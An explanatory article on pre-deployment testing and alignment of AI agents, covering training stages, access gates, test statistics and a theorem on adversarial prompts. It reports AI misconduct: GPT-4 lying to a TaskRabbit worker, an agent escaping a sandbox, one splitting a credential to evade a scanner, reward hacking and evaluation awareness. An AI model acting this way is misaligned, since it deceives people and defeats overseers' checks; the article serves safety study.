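# Testing and aligning AI models before they are given tools or autonomy

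## Raw models, tuned models and the stages of access

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, at first only continues text. Its developer trains it further to follow some instructions and refuse others, then connects it to other software so that it can run commands, send messages or spend money. Testing and alignment before access means finding out how the model behaves, and training it to behave as its developer intends, before that software gives it access to anything important. How much sense this order makes depends largely on the model, the test and the kind of access, and people often fail to distinguish these when they call models "raw" or "safe".

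### From predicting text to following instructions

Pretraining comes first. The developer collects trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), largely from the web, and trains a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. At every position the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to raise the probability of the token that came next. In symbols, training maximises the sum of log p(token | all earlier tokens) over the whole collection. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the example of "The study found that", after which a model might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. To generate text, the program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

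Pretraining treats a question like any other text. As Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why*, a freshly pretrained model given the question "What is the capital of France?" may respond with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy, because one quiz question usually comes before another in the training text. The knowledge is in the weights, but the model hasn't been trained to give answers. Such a model is called a raw pretrained model, or base model. It also reproduces whatever misinformation and abuse its training text contained.

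Post-training covers everything after that. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which people or other models write instructions paired with good responses, and the network trains on them with the same next-token objective as before. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, was trained on roughly 13,000 such examples by Barolo's count, while current developers often use millions. In preference training, which comes next, annotators compare several responses to one prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which response they will prefer, and further training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimization, which takes less compute, skips the second network and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves.

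The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks. The model attempts a mathematics problem, a code repair or a search, a program checks the result, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the solution, so the model can become better than its demonstrators. Flattery does not affect the check, but the program can measure the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 while real accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

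The stages come in this order because reinforcement learning can only strengthen things the model already does some of the time. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score and the model has nothing to learn from, which is why Verma's first run had a reward of exactly zero for 156 steps. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists the same methods as the typical recipe, though large laboratories repeat the stages. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, built its reasoning model R1 with two rounds of supervised training, each followed by reinforcement learning.

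Safety training has no fixed place in this sequence. OpenAI began aligning GPT-4 before the model was trained, by reducing some kinds of sexual content in the pretraining data, and later fine-tuned it to refuse certain requests.

Post-training also changes what a model can do, though there is some dispute about how much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, attributes recent capability gains increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. Verma, working with small models, found that reinforcement learning mostly sharpened existing abilities. It raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries by about three points. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an ability that appears once in 64 attempts is of little use in a working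 agent, and much of what looks like new capability may be old capability that has become reliable.

### One request, three models

Post-trained models can differ sharply in what they will do. A safety-tuned model is trained to refuse harmful requests and to act as its developer intends. A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but has had little or no refusal training. Developers keep helpful-only models mainly for internal tests. For example, Anthropic tested several helpful-only snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 alongside safety-trained ones before releasing the model in February 2026.

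Suppose someone types, "Write a text message that looks like it comes from my bank and gets people to click a link." The raw model treats the line as the start of a document and might continue it with a list of similar requests, a forum thread in which other users reply with jokes and warnings, or, on some runs, the message itself. The helpful-only model writes a competent fake bank message and may offer a second version. The safety-tuned model declines and may explain how to recognise such messages.

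OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the report on tests and known problems published with the model in 2023, compares how two versions of GPT-4 answered the same prompts. The early version was fine-tuned to follow instructions, and the launch version had further training for harmlessness. When asked for a step-by-step way to launder money without detection, the early version supplied one and the launch version refused. OpenAI warned that it had picked the examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how often either version gives harmful answers. Even in these examples, the launch version did not always refuse, and when asked for a hateful post that would get past a platform's moderators, it wrote a politer one.

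The early version that gave harmful answers so readily had already had some post-training, so it was not the raw model. OpenAI left the base model out of the comparison because its outside experts had found it hard to use for bringing out the behaviour they were looking for. In conversation, at least, the first stage of post-training makes a model easier to use for both good and bad purposes, so a helpful-only model is plausibly more dangerous to give to a stranger than the raw model it was built from.

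### Agents, tools and permissions

All three models can only produce text. Without outside help, a model asked for today's weather in Vienna can invent an answer or reply that it doesn't have one. A tool call gets around this limit. The model writes structured text that names a function and its inputs, and ordinary software reads the text and runs the function.

The harness is the program around a model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory. Some writers call it a "scaffold", and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) describes how loosely the field uses such words. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, a set of instructions and a list of available tools, each with a description and the inputs it accepts. The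 model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool call, which may be after hundreds of calls. An agent is a model running in a loop like this one, where it chooses an action, receives the result and continues.

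Codex applies permissions in two ways. It puts a message near the start of the prompt that describes which folders the model may write to, what network access it has and when it must ask the user first. The effect of this message depends on how the model responds to it. Codex also has a sandbox that limits what a command can reach, whatever the model writes, but it covers only the built-in tool for running commands. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits, so an agent's commands can be tightly restricted while its other tools are not.

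Autonomy is how much a model may do without a person approving each step, and it can vary while the tools stay the same. An agent that can run any command but must wait for approval before each one has a powerful tool and very little autonomy. If the user switches off the approvals, the agent has a great deal of autonomy. Mistakes matter more as autonomy grows, because each action changes the situation in which the model chooses the next. With a tool for sending texts and no approval step, a helpful-only model sends the fake bank message before anyone reviews it.

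### Two kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries, and an alignment test measures what it tends to do when it has a choice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly distinguishes what a model can do from whether it will behave as intended. The same test environment can serve both purposes. For example, a sandboxed server might contain an administrator's password in a stray file. In a capability test, the tester tells the agent to take over the server and counts how often it succeeds. In an alignment test, the tester gives the agent a routine task that it cannot finish with its own permissions and checks whether it uses the password.

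Capability tests and alignment tests call for different models. A capability test goes wrong if the model refuses, because the refusal hides an ability that someone else may find a way to bring out. This is much of the reason developers keep helpful-only models. Bringing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or extra training, is called elicitation. An alignment test has to be run on the model that people will use, because a change in training can change the tendency being studied.

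Tests for dangerous capabilities and tests of an agent's behavior also call for different calculations. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of single attempts, which means it succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Its chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts is about 98% (1 − 0.25³). For a dangerous capability, the chance of at least one success matters most, since a person with bad intentions can try again. For an agent's behavior, the chance of succeeding every time is more relevant, because one bad action in a long series may be enough to cause harm.

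Testers also have to check what an agent did, not just what it reports. When an agent says it has booked a flight, Anthropic judges the outcome by whether a reservation exists in the database. The harness shapes what the model sees and can do, so a test of an agent always tests the model and the harness together. A good result may not hold for the same model in a different harness.

Developers also respond to the results differently. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a developer may add safeguards against misuse, such as refusals, if a model does well at hacking or biology, and may disclose the problem or postpone the release if the model lies or takes actions it wasn't assigned. Ideally, the developer then fixes what it can and tests again.

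### Three stages of access

During sandboxed training and testing, a model acts only inside environments its developer built for that purpose. Internal deployment begins when the developer's own staff and systems start using the model for real work. Release makes it available to people outside the organization. A developer can put a gate before any of these stages, which is a review the model must pass before it receives more access.

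"Align first, tools later" can't be followed literally, even in a sandbox, because training and testing both require tools. Models learn to use tools by using them, and in reinforcement learning on agent tasks they repeatedly run code or search while still in training. CSIS recommends that tests before deployment include tools, memory and long-running goals, since a model may behave differently with them than without. An alignment test without tools would therefore be weak evidence about an agent that has them. The practical question is when to give a model *real* access, meaning access to accounts, data and machines whose misuse would hurt somebody.

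Discussion of that question long centred on release, but much of the real access now comes earlier. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026, its first review at that point in a model's development, and published the model's *System Card* (2026) in April. Some models never go further than internal use. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes one that Anthropic considers somewhat more capable than its Mythos 5 and intends only for internal use. Internal deployment can also serve as a test, though it exposes real systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) recounts how limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then partly restored access.

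Developers may need to meet safety conditions before running a model even in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, and reports a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning while staff hardened the research environments. Models can also be released with different degrees of access. A company can cut off a model that it serves from its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights it has published. Developers who publish weights often release the base model alongside the tuned one.

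The best-known early attempt to test a model for autonomy before release dates from 2023. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, early versions of GPT-4, and ARC put them in a simple loop that let the model run code, reason in writing and delegate to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, copy itself and make itself harder to stop. OpenAI reported that it could not, but added that a reliable judgement would require the final model and fine-tuning by ARC, and ARC had access to neither. In the best-remembered episode, the model hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told the worker that it was a person with poor eyesight. The sandbox was far from sealed, since an unreleased model was dealing with a real person on a real website.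 ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much help the model had. The prompt told it to hire someone and supplied the account and a debit card, a researcher operated the browser by hand, and at one point the researcher replaced the model's reasoning with a hint. The attempt still failed, because the CAPTCHA expired. But the model wrote the lie itself, so a capability test had produced an alignment finding. In a follow-up that December, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), from the same group, by then called METR, built four agents for similar tasks and intervened only to get past refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports no successes in 100 trials on tasks of this kind.

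## Arguments for testing first, and what a clean test can prove

The simplest reason to test a model before giving it access to tools is that some actions can't be undone. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but a payment or a deletion takes effect as soon as the software carries it out. While GPT-4 was still being tested, it lied to a TaskRabbit worker, and nothing OpenAI later did to the model could take that back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?*, warns that people have less chance to step in before an agent's failure does harm.

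Developers can usually withdraw an agent's access quickly, but that doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Cutting it off from a mail server, for example, doesn't recall the messages it has sent. Training is even harder to reverse, according to METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). A company that stops using a model internally ends the risks of internal use, but it still holds weights that somebody could steal. METR therefore wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use.

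Access also multiplies the harm that a given flaw can do. Expected harm is roughly the number of actions, times the share that go wrong, times the average damage when one does. Safety training lowers the share that go wrong, but autonomy raises the number of actions and tools raise the damage, so a failure rate that was tolerable in a chatbot may be intolerable in an agent built on the same model. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the same weakness can do more harm as autonomy grows. A model that gets facts wrong gives a wrong answer if it can only produce text. If it chooses tools, it may choose the wrong one, and errors compound over a long task. An agent given access to its user's bank account for shopping could empty the account. The paper's evidence is a survey of research, product descriptions and news, with no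 count of accidents. It also finds that some benefits grow with autonomy, so testing for too long would delay them.

Testing before sale is early enough for most products, such as METR's examples of cars, toys and medical devices, because they mainly endanger the people who use them. A powerful AI model can do harm before it has any customers. Staff may misuse it, or an agent working inside the company may sabotage research or copy its own weights to outside computers. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) considers a company that automates its research and development with a model that is scheming, or hiding its real aims, without the company's knowledge. That model would help build its own successors. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* raises a similar worry that a misaligned model used to automate safety research could sabotage the work meant to catch it.

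These scenarios are no longer remote. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents used inside such companies could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working without any person knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so. METR does not report that any did. Agents can also damage a developer's systems in mundane ways. OpenAI describes an internal agent that tried to kill every process it had permission to stop. The command had no effect only because it timed out.

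The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a deeper difficulty he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". At some point people give an AI a real opportunity to do catastrophic harm and rely on it to decline. They can't test that moment, because a failed test would be the catastrophe. They can only test safe situations and try to make sure that the good behaviour carries over. Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless, since people trust close friends who have never had the chance to kill them, and the moon landing worked the first time. But as models become more capable, there are fewer situations in which testing is safe. Tests therefore can't reproduce the irreversible failures that make the strongest case for testing first.

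### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI has long held that developers learn to make models safe partly by releasing them in steps. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single jump, and thought the only way to prepare was to treat weaker systems with outsized caution, as it did when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with developers learning something from each one about the next, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If a model's risks outweighed its benefits, however, the company might limit it to trusted users or constrained settings, or release things the model had made without releasing the model itself.

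The best evidence for this view is that some failures have appeared only in use. When earlier OpenAI models ran into the limits of a sandbox, they stopped and returned to the user. The long-running model that OpenAI paused in 2026 often kept trying, and in one case it spent an hour finding a way out. Tests designed around less persistent models could easily miss this. Similarly, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, the most concerning behaviours of Claude Mythos Preview emerged only after the 24-hour review, in monitored internal use.

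The blogger thezvi replies in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that gradual release can work if each failure leads the developer to the underlying problem. If the developer only patches the latest symptom, the model still has the tendency that produced it, and later versions will be better at getting past the patch. thezvi adds in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that precautions that suited one model may stop working on the next, so a good record with earlier systems is weaker evidence than it seems. Carlsmith's point also applies, since a developer has to survive a failure to learn from it.

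The two sides differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. OpenAI calls tests before deployment essential, and both companies found their problems during limited, monitored use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to staff use, and another before it goes to outside users. OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring early on, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment as access widens. The two sides still disagree about how much a test must show before the first limited use, and whether failures during that use will do little harm.

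### Limits outside the model

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers cannot train a model to act safely. They distinguish harmful content from harmful actions. Disinformation is equally harmful whoever asks for it, so a model can in principle learn to recognise and withhold it. But the harm an action does can depend on who requested it. The command `delete_user(7731)` is harmless as text, and running it may be routine if an administrator asked for the deletion, but disastrous if the instruction came from a web page the agent was reading.

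Li and Zhao write auth(a) for the authority that an action *a* uses and A for the authority the user granted. An action stays within bounds only if auth(a) ⊆ A, meaning that it uses no authority beyond what was granted. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder. The agent meets this condition if it uses a tool limited to that folder, but not if it uses a tool with power over the whole account, even if the folder ends up looking the same. A test that only records whether the agent refused or complied would record the same result in both cases, because the agent complied in both. Li and Zhao also require that the action accomplish what the user intended and that it not be controlled by an instruction planted by an outsider.

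They argue that training on the text the model reads can't teach it to respect the grant, because the grant isn't in that text. They would put a checker between the model and its tools. The checker holds the grant, compares each proposed action with it, and permits the action, narrows it or asks a person. This follows the old security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. They also see a case for removing some safety training, because that training made agents less safe in experiments they cite.

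Li and Zhao state the premise too strongly. A harness can write the grant into the prompt, as OpenAI's Codex does with its folder and network permissions, and a model could learn to follow it. They have a stronger argument for enforcement outside the model, because a prompt can't guarantee that a model will comply, and an attacker may be able to add instructions to it.

The best reply starts from problems that Li and Zhao themselves list as open. Nobody has a good way to write down A for an open-ended task, to track where each instruction came from through a chain of tools, or to divide the grant among an agent's helpers. Suppose a company asks an agent to speed up its training code. The grant has to include permission to edit that code, so an edit that quietly weakens a safety check satisfies auth(a) ⊆ A. The edit goes against the company's intent, but a checker that compares authority with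 authority cannot detect that. In an example from OpenAI, an internal agent split a credential into fragments so that a scanner would not recognise it. Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable. External limits reduce how much a test has to prove, because they restrict what a bad tendency can affect, but the developer still needs to know how the model behaves inside its grant. Somebody also has to test the limits, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its containment.

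### Refusing full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out fully autonomous agents whatever the tests showed. At the lowest of their levels of autonomy, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches of a program, then chooses tools and their inputs, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond constraints that people set in advance. Below that level, developers control what code the agent can reach and can block dangerous code, but they can't block code that doesn't exist until the agent writes it. Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms. They cite a 1980 incident in which computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered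 the error by comparing different warning systems.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion but defines a fully autonomous AI differently, as one that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. According to Mitchell and colleagues, supporters of full autonomy hope that it would help people understand human intelligence and compensate for human error. Some also believe that artificial general intelligence would be fully autonomous by nature and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that if anyone builds such a system, people should keep some control over it.

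A more practical reply is to set autonomy by degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes five levels and treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. A capable model can then work under close supervision, with more freedom for some tasks than for others. The ban's scope also depends heavily on its wording. Mitchell and colleagues' table describes the highest level of autonomy as a model that creates and executes new code, which would cover coding agents already in wide use. Their text adds "beyond predefined constraints", which would exempt an agent in a well-built sandbox. On that reading, they mostly want people to keep enforceable limits, which is close to what Li and Zhao want.

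### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose a tester runs an agent *n* times and sees no failures. If the runs are independent and each has the same chance *p* of failure, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold for calling a clean record surprising. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

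| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% | about 100 |

The bound means that an agent with a higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. The agent's true failure rate could still be zero. The bound doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the agent is safe, since that probability would depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. It also counts every failure equally, whether a misfiled document or a deleted database.

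Detecting rare failures requires very large tests. A tester needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once. A test of 1,000 runs would miss it about nine times in ten. At the same rate, an agent that performs a million tasks will fail about 100 times, so a developer can find no failures in testing and still see them regularly soon after release.

Long tasks make this worse. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, the chance of at least one failure in a 500-step task is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. To bring that below 1%, the risk per step has to fall to about 1 in 50,000. Showing this takes about 150,000 clean steps by the 3/n rule, or 300 clean runs of the whole task.

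Counting whole tasks is safer, because steps within a task are rarely independent. An agent that has started to work around a restriction may well continue, so failures cluster. For the same average risk per step, fewer than 39% of tasks then go wrong, but those that do may fail repeatedly. The test runs also have to be independent. Running thirty scenarios a thousand times each produces 30,000 runs, but they mostly show how the agent handles those thirty scenarios.

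### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A test that records only pass or fail loses information. Two prompts may both get a refusal, even though one would get a harmful answer once in 500 tries and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt, or calculate the chance of a particular harmful answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each token.

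If each prompt has its own probability pᵢ of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer in *n* uses is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). The 39% figure above assumes every pᵢ is the same. Most of the danger often comes from a few prompts with unusually high pᵢ, and a small test probably won't contain the worst prompts that millions of users will send. Jones and colleagues use the worst prompts in the test to estimate how bad those would be.

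The researchers convert each elicitation probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that near the top of many distributions, the share S of prompts scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale: log S = aψ + b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the point where S = 1/n. Converting the score at that point back into a probability gives a forecast for the worst of *n* prompts. For example, they can use the growth from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% of a 1,000-prompt test to predict the worst prompt in 100,000.

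They tried this on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, but across all their settings the average miss was a factor of about 50. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. They also found that the combined risk can be high even when no single prompt is likely to work.

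The evidence for agents is thinner. Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different descriptions of its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But they warn that a model's choices on such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work. They also checked the method only on simulated deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, while popular models answer billions of prompts. A tester can learn more from a small test with this method than with the 3/n rule, but only if the tail keeps the same shape well beyond anything the tester has seen.

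### A theorem about prompts

Forecasts of this kind concern prompts that people happen to send. An attacker can search for the one that works, and Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions it always exists. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved source of text, P₊, and a badly behaved one, P₋:

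P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt, and safety training can make it very small. If the bad component is more likely than the good one to produce a given prompt, that prompt increases the bad component's weight and shifts the model's continuation towards it. Each sentence typical of P₋ multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by about e^β on average, where β measures how easy it is to tell the two components apart. After enough such sentences the bad component dominates, however small α was.

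Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and assume that the bad component's average score never rises above some negative number γ. Their theorem shows that, for any small ε, some prompt of (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences lowers the whole model's average score below γ + ε. For two behaviours in Meta's LLaMA models, they estimate that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 18, the bad component starts with a weight of about 1 in 66 million. With β at 5 and ε at 0.1, five sentences are then enough to lower the score that far, and making α a thousand times smaller would add only about one and a half more.

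Two common safeguards don't change this. A developer can begin every conversation with instructions to behave well, but the length of the prompt an attacker needs grows only in proportion to the length of those instructions. Picking the best-behaved of several answers adds only a term to the required length that grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. The researchers trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to behave badly and fed its text to the original, which began to behave badly after a few sentences. They also found that β was about five times smaller in the raw pretrained model than in the tuned one. They conjecture that training on human feedback may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to elicit.

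Wolf and colleagues' theorem assumes that a whole component of the model stays bad whatever the prompt, and stays distinguishable from the good component as the prompt grows. It also assumes that the attacker can use a long enough prompt and that the weights stay fixed. People sometimes summarise the result as "anything with a non-zero probability can be prompted", which is too broad, because a language model gives every sentence some probability. Wolf and colleagues cannot extract the true components from a real model, so their experiments use specially trained stand-ins. The theorem shows that a harmful prompt exists, not how often anyone will find it, and it does not cover a checker that blocks the resulting action. But the prompt need not come from the user, because an agent also reads web pages, files and messages, any of which may contain an attacker's text.

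### When the test differs from real use

The 3/n rule bounds the failure rate on the test. The bound applies to real use only if the test tasks are a fair sample of the real ones and the model behaves the same way on both. A thousand clean runs on ten-minute tasks provide little evidence about tasks that last a week, and more ten-minute runs would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. Jones and colleagues explicitly assume that test and use draw prompts from the same distribution, and note that attackers may adapt and that users may put a model to new purposes. They suggest also measuring elicitation probabilities during real use, so that the forecast can be updated as use changes. The developer would then be learning from deployment, but would get a warning earlier than if it waited for a failure.

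Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes clean runs weaker evidence about real use, even when the tasks look identical. Suppose a model sometimes misbehaves, but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Only 300 of 3,000 clean runs are then evidence about real use. The upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour is about 1%, ten times the 0.1% that the tester would report. If the model recognises every test, the clean runs set no upper bound. Forecasts from elicitation probabilities go wrong for the same reason, because the probabilities measured in the test are too low and the line fitted to them is therefore wrong.

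Neither problem affects Wolf and colleagues' theorem, because it concerns the model's possible responses to any prompt and does not rely on test results. In their terms, signs of a test could act as a prompt that favours the well-behaved component, and signs of real work could favour the other. The theorem's guarantee can still fail to hold for other reasons, for instance if the developer retrains the model or limits the length of its prompts.

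Repeated testing also makes it more likely that an unsafe model will pass by luck. When a model fails, its developer normally retrains it and tests again. Suppose every new version is still unsafe and each has a 5% chance of passing. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Training can make this worse by teaching the model to avoid whatever the test detects. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its plan to audit models, retrain them when an audit finds a problem, and keep monitoring them after release. It thinks a developer with many excellent and varied checks might plausibly repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, while one with only two or three checks could be misled after a handful of cycles. These figures are judgements. Anthropic also proposes testing the checks by having researchers who know all of them build a deliberately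 misaligned model and try to get it through. If the model gets through, the checks are inadequate, but catching it would be only indirect evidence of safety, because a model can be misaligned in many other ways.

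## Experiments on what a raw pretrained model can do as an agent

Capability tests can also mislead, because a model that fails a task may have the ability but not yet have been given the prompt, tools or training that would bring it out. The problem is worst for raw pretrained models, which make poor agents even at tasks they know a lot about.

### METR's test of GPT-4 before and after tuning

The most direct measurement dates from March 2024 and was made on models that are now long out of date. METR (formerly ARC Evals) wanted to know how much safety margin an evaluator should leave for improvements made after a test, either by the developer or by someone who had stolen the weights. These improvements, which Davidson (2023) named "post-training enhancements", include teaching a model to browse the web, fine-tuning it on selected data and running it as an agent.

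METR assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Agents had to solve programming puzzles, repair faulty servers, build a small web service, or keep a process running while another program tried to shut it down. Families that METR classed as question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weighting. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, which METR intended to be at least ten times what an efficient solution needed. Scores had levelled off by that limit, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

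METR ran the raw and tuned versions of GPT-4 in the same simple harness, which treated the model's text as commands and offered only Bash and Python. The raw version's prompt was adjusted to include a worked example of an agent's behaviour. The raw version solved 5±2% of the tasks, while the tuned version from June 2023 solved 30±6%. METR then improved the harness around the June model. The best harness had tools for browsing and editing files, and used a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at every step. With it, the June model solved 38±6% of the tasks, but the gain was not statistically significant.

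OpenAI's post-training raised the score about as much as switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 did in METR's best harness. A more elaborate harness didn't always help. Two open-source harnesses, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

The raw model's 5% is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on its prompts and thought better results were likely possible. The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap between the raw and tuned models, because METR kept some task families only after an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo, a tuned model, had solved some of their tasks. Other limits could have hidden further gains. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public interface, it left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations, and it didn't choose the tasks for their danger. The experiment gives a rough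 estimate of the gap for one model from 2023.

### Why a raw model makes a poor agent

METR did not sort the raw model's failures by cause, but other work suggests several causes. One is formatting, since a harness can only run an action that it can parse. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that raw models often gave unformatted or nonsensical answers when the prompt contained no examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a raw model, describes formatting errors and such large variation between samples that the model's developers scored hard problems over many attempts. Formatting errors matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, whose reader can overlook a stray heading. If an agent formats each action correctly 98% of the time and the harness allows no second chance, it gets through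 50 steps only about 36% of the time.

A raw model also does not keep to one role. Besides answering a question with more questions, it may repeat the request or add background to it, as Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. This habit does more damage in an agent's loop. A transcript of computer work contains commands, their output and people's comments, and a model trained to continue transcripts can write any of these, including invented output for a command that the harness has never run.

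Raw pretrained models also have trouble persisting at a task, for a similar reason. Pretraining rewards predicting the likely continuation, whether or not it completes the task. The web contains many abandoned threads and failed sessions, so after an error message, a likely continuation may be text in which someone gives up.

### How far a few examples go

A raw model still has much of the knowledge it needs. Lin and colleagues took answers written by the chat version of Llama 2, a Meta model, and checked how the raw version ranked each token that the chat version had chosen. Over 1,000 requests, the raw version ranked the chosen token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and the two versions differed most near the start of an answer.

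These figures overstate how well the raw model would do alone, because at every position it is continuing the tuned model's text. Across three pairs of models, 5–7% of the tuned model's tokens were not among the raw model's three most likely choices. In a 200-token answer, that is 10 to 14 places where the raw model would probably have chosen a different token.

Lin and colleagues then tried to close the gap with a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, which contained general instructions and three worked examples and stayed the same for every request. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the answers from 1 to 5. The raw 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with this prompt, slightly above the 4.67 of Meta's chat version. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 4.33 with the prompt, against 4.47 for its chat version.

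A later paper, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024), reported less favourable results. With the same prompt, raw models fell short of their official tuned versions in all but two cases, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. The raw models did much worse on the second turn of a conversation, perhaps because the prompt showed only single-turn exchanges. This matters for agents, which may need hundreds of turns. Lin and colleagues wrote that coding, mathematics and interactive agents might still require tuning, and METR's raw agent scored 5% even with a worked example in its prompt.

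### Many tries at the same problem

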